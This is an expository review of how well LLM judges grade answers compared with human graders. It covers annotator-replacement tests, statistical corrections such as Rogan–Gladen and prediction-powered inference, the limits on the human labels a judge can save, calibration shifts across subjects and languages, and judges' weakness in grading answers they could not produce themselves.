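A small pilot compared GPT-4.1 with human graders. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays each, and three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology graded 48 biology answers. GPT-4.1's error on the essays was three percentage points lower than the administrative assistants' 16%, a statistically significant difference. Its error on the biology answers was 1.5 points lower than the research assistants' 14%, which could easily be due to chance.

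The difference in cost is much clearer. Grading 47 essays took a person about five hours and cost $300, while GPT-4.1 took ten seconds and cost 19 cents. Even if the person were paid typical rates for online crowd work, the model would be at least 400 times cheaper. These figures leave out the cost of the expert grades, which Dev and colleagues needed to establish that the judge was accurate.

They recommend using judges to replace or assist non-expert graders, and checking the judges against specialists before deployment. The pilot had only six human graders, so its support for the first recommendation is weak, although a judge only has to be about as good as those graders because it costs less. The pilot can't show that a judge matches experts, because the experts' grades were the ground truth and no separate group of experts took the same test.

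### A test for replacing a particular grader

Calderon and colleagues designed a procedure that treats no single grader as the ground truth. Their alternative annotator test asks whether a judge would be as good a choice as one more person from the same group. It works as follows:

1. At least three people and the judge grade the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, for each item, whether the judge or that person is closer to the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
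3. The researcher calculates the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge.
4. A t-test checks whether the judge's share is greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε (epsilon), for the judge being cheaper.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

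Suppose three people give an answer 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, and the judge gives it 7. If the researcher sets aside the person who gave 8, the judge's mark is closer than that person's to the other two marks. The judge is also closer when the person who gave 6 is set aside, and ties with the person who gave 7, so it does at least as well as each person. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always gives the group's average mark or, for categories, its majority label.

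Scoring a judge by its agreement with human graders can favor the less accurate judge on questions of fact. If all three graders think that a repealed rule on landlords' notice is still in force, a judge that makes the same mistake will score higher than one that applies the current law.

The result also depends on the allowance, ε, which Calderon and colleagues set at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled graders and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost more. Suppose the judge does at least as well as an expert on 65% of items, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 80%. With enough items the judge still wins, because the allowance lowers the expert's 80% to 60%. The judge is better value for money in this case, even though it grades less well than the expert.

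With models from 2024, at least one judge passed on nine of ten datasets. The exception was MT-Bench, the test that made LLM judges popular. Results also varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with those about shape.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) ran a revised version of the test, which doesn't need the same people to grade every item, with 18 models, many of them small, on 20 datasets. It repeatedly draws three human grades for each item, swaps one for the judge's, and checks that disagreement among the three grades rises by no more than about 10%. Judges passed in 35% of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 47% if each model used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets.

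Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every judge passed on identifying sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness. People agreed with each other almost perfectly on that dataset (0.90 on a scale similar to kappa), and replacing a person with even the best model lowered agreement to 0.61. A judge can also pass overall but fail against one group of people. On a dataset about chatbot safety, three of the four models that passed overall failed when compared with the Latinx graders alone.

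Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt on one dataset of labelled photographs with known correct answers. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is encouraging, but people labelled these photographs correctly 94% of the time, so their consensus was a good guide to the truth. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect errors that the judge shares with the human graders.

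The best evidence here for replacing experts comes from law. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. Three models grade each open answer and the lowest mark counts, which limits the effect of a model overrating answers from related models. Three lawyers who had completed or were working on doctorates marked 50 answers from 0 to 10, and the paper applied the original test with no allowance for cost. When the judge was compared with each lawyer in turn, its mark was closer to the average of the other two lawyers' marks on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers, so it beat all three.

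The lawyers' marks differed from each other by almost two points on average, so a judge that stayed near the middle could easily come closer to one lawyer's mark than another lawyer did. Fan and colleagues had also tuned the judge's prompt to check answers against reference answers written by the professors. Much of the legal expertise in the marking therefore still came from people, and the judge took over applying it to each answer.

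## Correcting the judge's scores with a small human sample

In the law exam study, Fan and colleagues used 50 human-marked answers to check whether their judge was good enough to replace a lawyer. A developer could instead use a sample like this to correct the judge's overall score. People would still decide what counts as a good answer, but they might grade 100 answers instead of several thousand. Because the correction applies only to the overall score, the developer could learn that the judge's pass rate is ten points too high without learning which passes were mistakes.

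### From the judge's pass rate to the true one

Suppose a judge passes or fails each answer, and let θ (theta) be the share of answers that are really acceptable. Let q1 be the judge's sensitivity and q0 its specificity, so it passes a share q1 of the acceptable answers and wrongly passes a share 1 − q0 of the unacceptable ones. Its overall pass rate, p, is therefore

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

If half the answers are acceptable, with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, then p = 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. The judge rates 60% of the answers acceptable when only 50% are.

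The bias can raise or lower a system's score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that a judge with these error rates overrates systems whose true score is below 75% and underrates those above it. A system with a true score of 90% would get 84%, because the judge has few bad answers to pass by mistake and many good ones to fail by mistake.

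Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

In the example, the formula gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50, the true score. The denominator is the judge's discrimination. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

A developer doesn't know q1 and q0 and has to estimate them from the calibration set. Lee and colleagues simulated this 10,000 times for each of 21 true scores, with 1,000 answers graded by the judge alone and 200 graded by both people and the judge. Each time, they calculated a 95% confidence interval, which is a range that should contain the true score in 95% of repetitions. The corrected intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time, whatever that score was. Intervals based on the raw pass rate almost never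 contained it, except at a few values where the bias was small.

The formula becomes unreliable as discrimination approaches zero. Suppose another judge also has a sensitivity of 0.9, but its specificity is only 0.2, so its discrimination is 0.1. It passes 85% of the answers when half are acceptable. If the developer knows both error rates exactly, the formula still returns 50%. But an estimate of specificity from 50 bad answers is typically off by five or six points. An estimate of 0.25 gives a corrected score of 67%, and an estimate of 0.15 gives zero. The same five-point errors with the better judge would give 54% and 45%. When discrimination is exactly zero, the judge's pass rate doesn't depend on the quality of the answers, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

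Even with the better judge, the developer might get a more precise score from human grading alone. If people label 100 good and 100 bad answers for the calibration set, the corrected score has a margin of error of about nine points, however many answers the judge grades. If people instead grade 200 random answers from the system, the margin is about seven points. Lee and colleagues worked out when this formula beats human grading alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above roughly 0.85, or higher if the system's true score is far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of chatbot comparisons.

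### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same data more efficiently. The judge grades a large set of answers, and people and the judge both grade a small random sample. The estimate is

the judge's average on the large set + the average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the small sample

Suppose the judge passes 60% of several thousand answers. Humans grade 100 others, and compared with their grades, the judge wrongly passes 15 and wrongly fails 5. The human pass rate on those 100 is therefore 0.10 lower than the judge's, so the corrected pass rate is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. This calculation doesn't divide by the judge's discrimination, so a weak judge can't produce an extreme estimate.

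PPI is unbiased however bad the judge is, meaning that on average over many random samples, it would give the same score as the human graders. It therefore also reproduces any mistake that the graders share.

PPI++, a weighted version of PPI, starts from the human average and uses the judge to correct for a sample that happens to be easier or harder than the full set. Suppose people pass 52 of the 100 sampled answers, while the judge passes 63 of the same 100 and 60% of the large set. The sample was probably a little easier than the rest, so the human figure should come down. Plain PPI subtracts the whole three-point difference and gets 49%. PPI++ first multiplies the difference by a weight that depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. The best weight here is about 0.63, which gives 50.1%. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to the human ones, the weight would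 be zero and the estimate would stay at 52%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas for the variance of each method. If the judge's grades are free and unlimited, and half the answers are acceptable, the formulas imply these values for one human label:

| Method | Judge with q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.7 | Judge with q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
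| Human grades alone | 1 | 1 |
| Rogan–Gladen formula | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Plain PPI | 1.3 | 0.76 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 1.6 | 1.02 |

A value of 1.6 means that 100 human labels combined with the judge give an estimate as precise as 160 human labels alone. The nearly blind judge adds at most 2%, and with plain PPI it makes the estimate less precise. Chen and colleagues prove that the Rogan–Gladen formula is less precise than plain PPI for any imperfect judge with some discrimination. They also prove that no standard method using the same yes-or-no data is more precise than PPI++ in large samples.

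If the judge gives marks from 1 to 5, there may be more precision to gain, because going from 4 to 5 might correspond to a much larger rise in human ratings than going from 3 to 4. In simulations of this kind, Chen and colleagues got the most precise results by estimating the average human rating for each mark separately, or by fitting a curve, instead of using one weight for the whole scale.

### What the correction achieves on real data

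Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with each of three other chatbots, with between 414 and 494 votes per pair. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges. They used a random tenth of the votes for calibration and repeated the test with 1,000 random splits. In three of the six combinations of judge and chatbot pair, the 90% interval around the raw score never contained the true win rate. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should, but they were 27 to 30 points wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to be of practical use.

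A simple calculation suggests that the roughly 45 human votes in each calibration set would have given an interval about 25 points wide on their own. The correction removed the judges' bias, but the judges therefore seem to have added almost no precision. This is not surprising, since their estimated discrimination was only 0.14 to 0.46.

The judge helped more with search results in Divekar (2026), *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*. Divekar, who works at Amazon, estimated the share of relevant products among the first four results of a shopping search. People labelled the results of 30 searches, and Claude 3 Sonnet judged the results of 60,000. Adding Sonnet's judgments reduced the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, from 4.45 to 3.50, the same gain as labelling about 1.6 times as many searches by hand. The smaller Claude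 3 Haiku reduced it to 3.86 and cost $79 instead of $946. *PRECISE* (2026), the full paper on the method, suggests that Sonnet did better because its confidence scores separated relevant from irrelevant products more clearly. Judging 3,000 searches gave nearly the same standard error as judging 60,000.

Divekar then used the method to choose between three versions of a live search system. Experts spent two hours producing 100 labels, and the judge added 8,400. The judge's raw scores could not separate the three versions, but the corrected scores ranked one new version first, the other second and the existing system last. An A/B test, which shows different versions to different users, confirmed this order, and the winning version raised daily sales by 4.07%.

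This is encouraging because the confirmation came from users' behaviour rather than more grading. But it is one ranking of three systems, which a random guess would get right one time in six, and sales are only a proxy for relevance. Divekar's explanation also seems incomplete. It attributes the failure of the raw scores to a bias that inflated all three versions' scores similarly, but adding the same amount to every score wouldn't change the gaps between them.

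*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives rules of thumb, based on simulations, for when a judge is worth using. They use ρ² (rho squared), the squared correlation between the judge's grades and human ones. A judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. With the judge's help, one human label is worth up to about 1.7 labels without it at a ρ² of 0.4, and at most 1.25 at 0.2. The judge that turned 50% into 60% has a ρ² of 0.375, just below the level that makes a judge worth using. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels to calculate anything.

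### Why the saving is often less than half

A better judge makes each human label worth more, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the gain is limited when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. In that case, a human label is worth at most two, so the judge saves at most half the human labels, even if it grades infinitely many answers. The theorem assumes that:

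- people and the judge both give each answer a yes-or-no grade;
- the judge's grades are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are;
- people grade a random sample of the answers;
- the correction method is unbiased.

The proof first shows that no method meeting these conditions can beat PPI++. Dorner and colleagues use the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result, to calculate the minimum variance of any unbiased estimate, and find that it equals the variance of PPI++. With unlimited judge grades, the value of a human label under PPI++ is 1 / (1 − ρ²), so a value above two would require a ρ² above one half.

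They then show that such a judge can't reach a ρ² above one half. Let b be the share of answers the model gets right. The variance of the human grades is b(1 − b), and 1 − ρ² is the part of it that the judge's grades leave unexplained. Now replace each "pass" or "fail" with the probability that an answer with that verdict is right. If the judge errs at least as often as the model, the average squared error of these probabilities is at least (1 − b)/2. The unexplained share is therefore at least

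[(1 − b)/2] / [b(1 − b)] = 1/(2b)

A human label is then worth at most 2b, and b can't exceed 1. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the limit is 1.4.

A judge's low error rate means little when the model it grades is rarely wrong, since a judge that passes every answer would also have one. A judge can have the right pass rate and still be useless. If 90% of the answers were acceptable and the judge passed 90% at random, its raw score would be correct and it would agree with people 82% of the time. But the developer would need as many human labels to confirm that score as to measure the system directly.

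Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, by grading models against another model's answers. Adding the judge's scores to the human labels helped less than doubling the number of labels, except when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. For many pairs of judge and model, it helped far less. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the benefit came close to that of doubling the labels for some models but never reached it. Replacing the yes-or-no verdicts with the judge's probabilities helped a little, but not enough to pass the limit when the judge was weaker than the model it judged.

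The theorem's limit is much looser when the judge is more accurate than the system. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make a human label worth up to four, and one that makes a tenth as many could make it worth up to twenty. The judge in the running example is right about 80% of answers from a system that gets 50% right, so the limit of two doesn't apply, although the judge still makes a human label worth only 1.6. The theorem matters most for new models that are better than any available judge, on tasks where checking an answer is about as hard as producing it. It also applies to human judges, so if crowd workers are less accurate than the model they grade, their labels can't reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

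The theorem also doesn't apply if a developer accepts a slightly biased estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the system's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a plausible range taken from the calibration set. A wrong range biases the estimate, but the restriction makes it vary less from sample to sample, which helps when there are few human labels. This reduced the mean squared error, which counts both bias and variance, by up to about 9% compared with other methods. Estimating separate error rates for answers on which the judge was more or less confident reduced it by up to about 30%. These improvements are useful, but human labels are still needed.

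### When the judge treats two models differently

Developers often want to compare several models, but collecting a calibration set for each one is expensive. The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects the judge's scores using only the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If these are the same for every model, a developer can measure them once and reuse them.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The models were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the judges were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. In biology, Mistral Large had a discrimination of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. For Gemma 4 31B the figures were 0.53 and 0.18. Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points better, but most of the methods put it behind:

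| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead in biology, in points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration set | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration sets | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate calibration sets | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared calibration set made the error worse, and the 95% intervals excluded zero. A developer would have concluded with apparent confidence that the better model was much worse. Separate calibration sets removed this false confidence, but the Rogan–Gladen intervals were then about 100 points wide. PPI++ correctly identified which model was better but overestimated its lead.

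The correction magnifies the error because it divides by the discrimination. Suppose two systems are equally good, but the judge gives one of them five extra points. Correcting both scores with a shared discrimination of 0.6 widens this false gap to about eight points, and a discrimination of 0.1 widens it to 50. Using another model's human labels in PPI++ doesn't avoid this problem. Fiedler shows that PPI++ would need a weight of one divided by the discrimination to remove the bias, which would turn it into the Rogan–Gladen formula.

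Mathematics was easier for both judges. Their discrimination was between 0.40 and 0.67, and the differences between the two models were small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 5.7 or 8.9 points, depending on the judge, although the models were actually within half a point of each other. PPI++ with separate calibration sets estimated the gap at less than one point.

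Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's discrimination for each model and the difference between models, with its confidence interval. In Fiedler's view, a small difference means only that there is no warning sign, and doesn't prove that sharing is safe. Checking the difference also requires human labels for each model, so sharing saves much less than it was supposed to.

Standard significance tests don't protect against this kind of bias either. Arawjo found that tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, and that for many numerical measures of agreement the risk is highest when people and the judge agree almost perfectly. A very consistent judge probably adds so little random noise that even a small bias towards one system can produce a significant result. In one demonstration, a judge with "substantial agreement" produced a highly significant result when there was no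 real difference, even though the simulated researchers had combined several judges and checked them against two human raters.

### Using a calibration set on another subject or language

A calibration set shows how a judge scores a particular set of answers. A correction based on it may not work on new material if the share of good answers or the judge's error rates are different.

Lee and colleagues show that the choice of method matters when the share of good answers changes but the judge's error rates don't. PPI assumes that the average gap between human and judge grades stays the same, but this gap depends on the share of good answers. The Rogan–Gladen formula requires only that the judge's error rates stay the same. If those change too, neither method is reliable.

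Suppose a developer calibrates the example judge on questions in English, where half the answers are acceptable. The developer then applies the old calibration to a set of easier English questions and to questions in another language, where the judge's specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.4:

| Score | Easier English questions | Another language |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 80% | 50% |
| Judge's raw score | 78% | 75% |
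| Rogan–Gladen formula | 80% | 75% |
| Plain PPI | 68% | 65% |
| PPI++ | 61% | 59% |

On the easier questions, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the right answer, while PPI makes a nearly correct raw score much worse. In the other language, every method overstates the system's quality, and nothing in the judge's own output reveals the problem. (PPI++ comes closest only because it stays near the old English score, which happened to be 50% as well.)

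The share of bad answers also affects how likely a warning is to be correct. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested judges on medical cases with deliberately inserted errors. For the strongest judge, 25% of warnings would be correct if 1% of cases contained an error, compared with 63% if 5% did. A hospital that measured the reliability of its warnings in one of these settings would therefore get a misleading estimate for the other, even though the judge is equally good in both.

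There is good evidence that error rates change between subjects. Gemma 4 31B's discrimination on Gemma 3's answers was 0.64 in mathematics and 0.18 in biology. The evidence on languages is much weaker. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three LLM judges were 7 to 11 points less accurate on non-English items, but there were only 36 of these, so chance could explain any one of the differences. Chen and colleagues name new cultural and geographic settings as a risk for calibration and leave the problem to future work.

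Changing the judge's prompt can have a similar effect. Many prompts include a few graded examples to show the judge what to do. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers the same and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" among these examples. Too many "yes" examples raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 points on NExT-QA, a set of questions about videos, while too many "no" examples had no comparable effect. The developer can at least fix this without more human grading, by running the judge with its new prompt on the answers that people have already graded. The same fix works when the developer replaces the judge with another model.

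A new language or subject requires new human labels, unless the developer has evidence that the judge makes the same errors there. A single random sample from all users may include too few conversations in some languages. If 5% of a chatbot's conversations are in Bengali, a sample of 200 will contain about ten of them. The full sample might be enough to correct the overall score, but ten conversations are far too few to measure the judge's errors in Bengali. Commey gives a price of about a dollar per grade, so 100 labels in each of 20 languages would cost about $2,000, provided the developer can find suitable graders in all of them.

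## Whether a judge can grade an answer it could not have given

When Fiedler tested Gemma 4 31B as a judge of Gemma 3's answers, Gemma 4 separated right answers from wrong ones far better in mathematics than in biology, possibly because it could work out more of the mathematics answers itself. This matters for the dispute between the proxy and substitution views. A good judge can grade systems that know more than it does if checking an answer is easier than producing one. But if grading takes the same knowledge as answering, a judge will do worst on the questions it finds hardest, and its agreement with people on easier questions won't show this.

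### When checking is easier than answering

Checking an answer is sometimes clearly easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone given 89 and 97 can confirm the answer in a minute. A developer can run a program on test cases without knowing how to write the program. Proof-checking software such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones. In each case the checker needs a procedure but doesn't need to know the answer in advance.

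No such procedure exists for an isolated fact, such as how much notice a landlord must give. A grader has to know the rule or look it up.

Many answers combine steps a judge can check on the page with facts that aren't there. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A business leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. It pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 a year later and $9,000 at the end, and the question asks how this affects its accounts for 2023. The right expense is $7,875, which is nine months' share of the $21,000 total. A judge can check that arithmetic on the page, but without the accounting rule that spreads the cost of such a lease evenly, it might accept an answer that reports the $3,000 actually paid.

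In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared the two skills directly. They took hard questions with known answers and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because GPT-4o wrote both answers, style gave the judge few clues. The 350 pairs covered general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a mistake.

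The same models also answered the questions themselves. GPT-4o answered 55% correctly and judged 57% of the pairs correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% and 64%, Llama 3.1 405B 58% and 57%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 40% and 47%. These percentages aren't fully comparable, because guessing helps more with only two answers to choose from. But the four models finished in the same order on both tasks, which suggests that judging used much the same ability as answering.

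All four models were better at judging maths than at doing it (75% against 59% for GPT-4o), presumably because a worked solution shows its steps. In coding, they were worse at judging programs than at writing them (60% against 74% for GPT-4o). The judges only read the programs, though running them would have settled many of those cases.

### Finance questions with and without a reference answer

The lease question comes from BFF-Bench, Krumdick and colleagues' set of 160 business and finance questions. Financial professionals wrote the questions and full reference answers from scratch, spending about an hour on each question. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 answers as correct, incorrect or "not sure".

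The professionals who wrote the finance questions also graded the answers. They had the reference answer, could look things up, and failed an answer if any part of it was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues set aside the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict, and published the grades as a dataset called VERDICTS.

Five of the six models then served as judges. In one test, a judge saw a right and a wrong answer to the same question, in both orders, and had to pick the right one. It did this with no reference, with a reference it had written itself, and with the human reference. Because the judges had also answered the questions, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge had got right from those it had got wrong. The table gives each judge's kappa with the human graders:

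| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Own reference | Human reference | Could not answer: no reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

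Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on questions it couldn't. When it graded the same answers to the second group with a human reference, its kappa rose to 0.83. This suggests that it had graded them poorly because it didn't know the right answers, not because answers to hard questions are harder for anyone to grade.

When GPT-4o wrote its own reference answers, its kappa rose to 0.86 on the questions it could answer and fell to 0.16 on the others, where its references were usually wrong too. This limits Zheng and colleagues' remedy for GPT-4's mistakes in grading maths, which was to have it solve each problem separately first. MT-Bench itself gives judges reference answers written by GPT-4 for its 40 maths and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of these references had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

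The team edited correct references to make the final answer wrong, to test how much harm a bad reference does. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' overall kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a wrong one. It was 0.50 with a reference taken from a different question, so the judges seem to have ignored irrelevant references but followed subtly wrong ones. In a few cases a judge detected the error and overruled the reference. References that GPT-4o had written and people had verified gave 0.61, fairly close to the 0.69 for human-written ones, so having a person check the reference seems to matter more than having a person write it.

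The design probably exaggerates the effect of missing knowledge, because the judges sometimes graded their own answers. When a judge had got a question wrong, its own answer could appear only as the wrong one in a pair, so any bias towards its own work lowered its kappa on those questions and raised it on the ones it had got right. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges passed more wrong answers when they had written them, particularly without a human reference. But this bias is hard to separate from missing knowledge, since a judge that gave a wrong answer because it lacked the right one would tend to accept the same answer when grading, even without favouring its own work.

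### Why judges pass wrong answers

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, put the link between answering and grading into a formula. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who compared correction methods.) They assume that a judge without a reference works out its own answer and passes the answer in front of it if the two match. Let c be the share of questions the judge gets right, and k the number of possible answers. The judge passes a right answer when it is right itself, so its sensitivity is c. It passes a wrong answer when it happens to make the same mistake, which has a probability of (1 − c)/(k − 1) if its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers. Its discrimination is therefore

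c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)

On questions with four options, a judge that answers 70% of them correctly passes 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so its discrimination is 0.6. A judge that answers 25% correctly does no better than guessing and has a discrimination of zero. When answers are free text, there are so many possible mistakes that two models rarely make the same one by chance, so discrimination is close to the judge's own accuracy, c.

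These values are upper limits, because models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. If every mistake by the 70% judge matched one by the model it grades, the judge would pass 30% of the wrong answers instead of 10%, and its discrimination would drop from 0.6 to 0.4. There is some evidence that models share errors to roughly this degree. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three LLM judges repeated 56% of another judge's wrong verdicts on health questions, about twice the 28% expected by chance. Those errors were shared between judges, but a judge seems just as likely to share errors with the system it grades.

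Chen and colleagues tested their model with Claude Sonnet judging answers by Claude Haiku, a smaller model from the same company. They measured how often Sonnet scored a right answer above a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. Sonnet did so 74% of the time on graduate-level science questions, 63% of which it could answer itself. On research mathematics, it did so 46% of the time and could answer only 27% of the questions itself, where guessing among the five options would give 20%. Four judges from other developers were also close to guessing, or worse, on the mathematics.

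On factual questions the figure was 86%, but it fell to 74% when Chen and colleagues compared only answers to the same question. A judge can appear to recognise right answers just by giving higher marks on easy questions, which most models get right, so checking it on a mix of easy and hard questions can mislead a developer.

Many judges are too generous with free-text answers, which the formula doesn't explain. It predicts a strict judge, because a judge that has the wrong answer in mind should reject almost everything, including the right answer. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to pass wrong answers when they had no reference. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings. In a subset compared with human grades, these changes generally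 brought the judges closer to people. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found a similar pattern in 12 judge models, whose ratings clustered near the top of the scale "because most responses seem strong in isolation".

A judge with no firm answer of its own probably relies on fluency, detail and general plausibility, and wrong answers from chatbots usually have all three. If the judge and the chatbot learned the same misconception from similar text, the judge may also find the chatbot's wrong answer plausible.

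### Comparisons with dietitians, psychologists and lawyers

If judges fall back on visible qualities, they should agree with lay people more than with experts. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) found this for diet and mental health in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They wrote 25 prompts for each field and had GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 answer them. In each field, ten experts (dietitians or clinical psychologists), ten lay people and GPT-4 chose the better answer to each prompt.

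| Agreement on which answer was better | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |

In their written explanations, the experts raised problems that GPT-4 often overlooked. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the user what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. A dietitian objected to a misleading claim about carbohydrates. GPT-4 mostly repeated details from the answers. It also tended to treat longer answers as clearer, while the psychologists worried that too much information could overwhelm a patient.

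With 25 prompts per field, the gap between experts and lay people seems to amount to four or five prompts. Experts also disagreed with GPT-4 about tone and length, so knowledge doesn't explain the whole gap. GPT-4 agreed with the psychologists 80% of the time and with the dietitians 56% of the time when the question was which answer was more accurate, but there were only about ten such comparisons in each field. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 agreed more with lay people partly because developers mostly train models on lay people's preferences.

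A Polish study found a much larger gap. Poland's National Appeal Chamber settles disputes over public contracts, and lawyers who want to join it must write a judgment on a fictional case. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had three models write one under exam conditions, with access to a database of laws and past rulings. The official examining committee graded the results, and so did GPT-4o:

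| Part of the mark | Grader | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik (a Polish model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, out of 100 | Committee | 37 | 30 | 8 |
| | GPT-4o | 88 | 90 | 85 |
| Use of legal provisions, out of 30 | Committee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | GPT-4o | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Language, out of 10 | Committee | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| | GPT-4o | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The pass mark was 50, so the committee failed all three models and GPT-4o would have passed them all. GPT-4o also gave Bielik's judgment, which the committee considered barely a draft, almost the same mark as the two much better ones. The committee and GPT-4o agreed most on language, which a grader can assess from the text alone. They disagreed most on the law, where the models had cited irrelevant and even nonexistent provisions. The committee admitted that the judgments looked convincing to them too at first, which Karp and colleagues call "deceptive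 plausibility".

Unlike most of the judges in the finance study, GPT-4o had the correct legal analysis and the official marking criteria in its prompt, so a missing answer can't explain its marks. A judge can grade a question like the one about the lease by comparing two figures. Grading a legal judgment takes legal skill even with the correct analysis at hand, because the judge has to work out whether a different line of argument applies the right provisions to the facts.

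The study covers only three judgments, one judge model and one prompt, so it can't show that LLM judges in general are bad at marking law. Fan and colleagues had more success with their judge for Swiss law exams. *Magis-Bench* (2026) used four newer judges and official marking criteria to grade answers to 74 questions from Brazilian exams for magistrates. The judges ranked 23 models almost identically (0.98 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings), so the rankings don't depend much on the choice of judge. But all four judges could still overrate fluent legal writing, and only a comparison with human examiners would reveal whether they do.

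### What stronger judges change

Most of these judges are now out of date. The finance study used models from 2024, GPT-4 graded the advice on diet and mental health, and GPT-4o graded the Polish exam.

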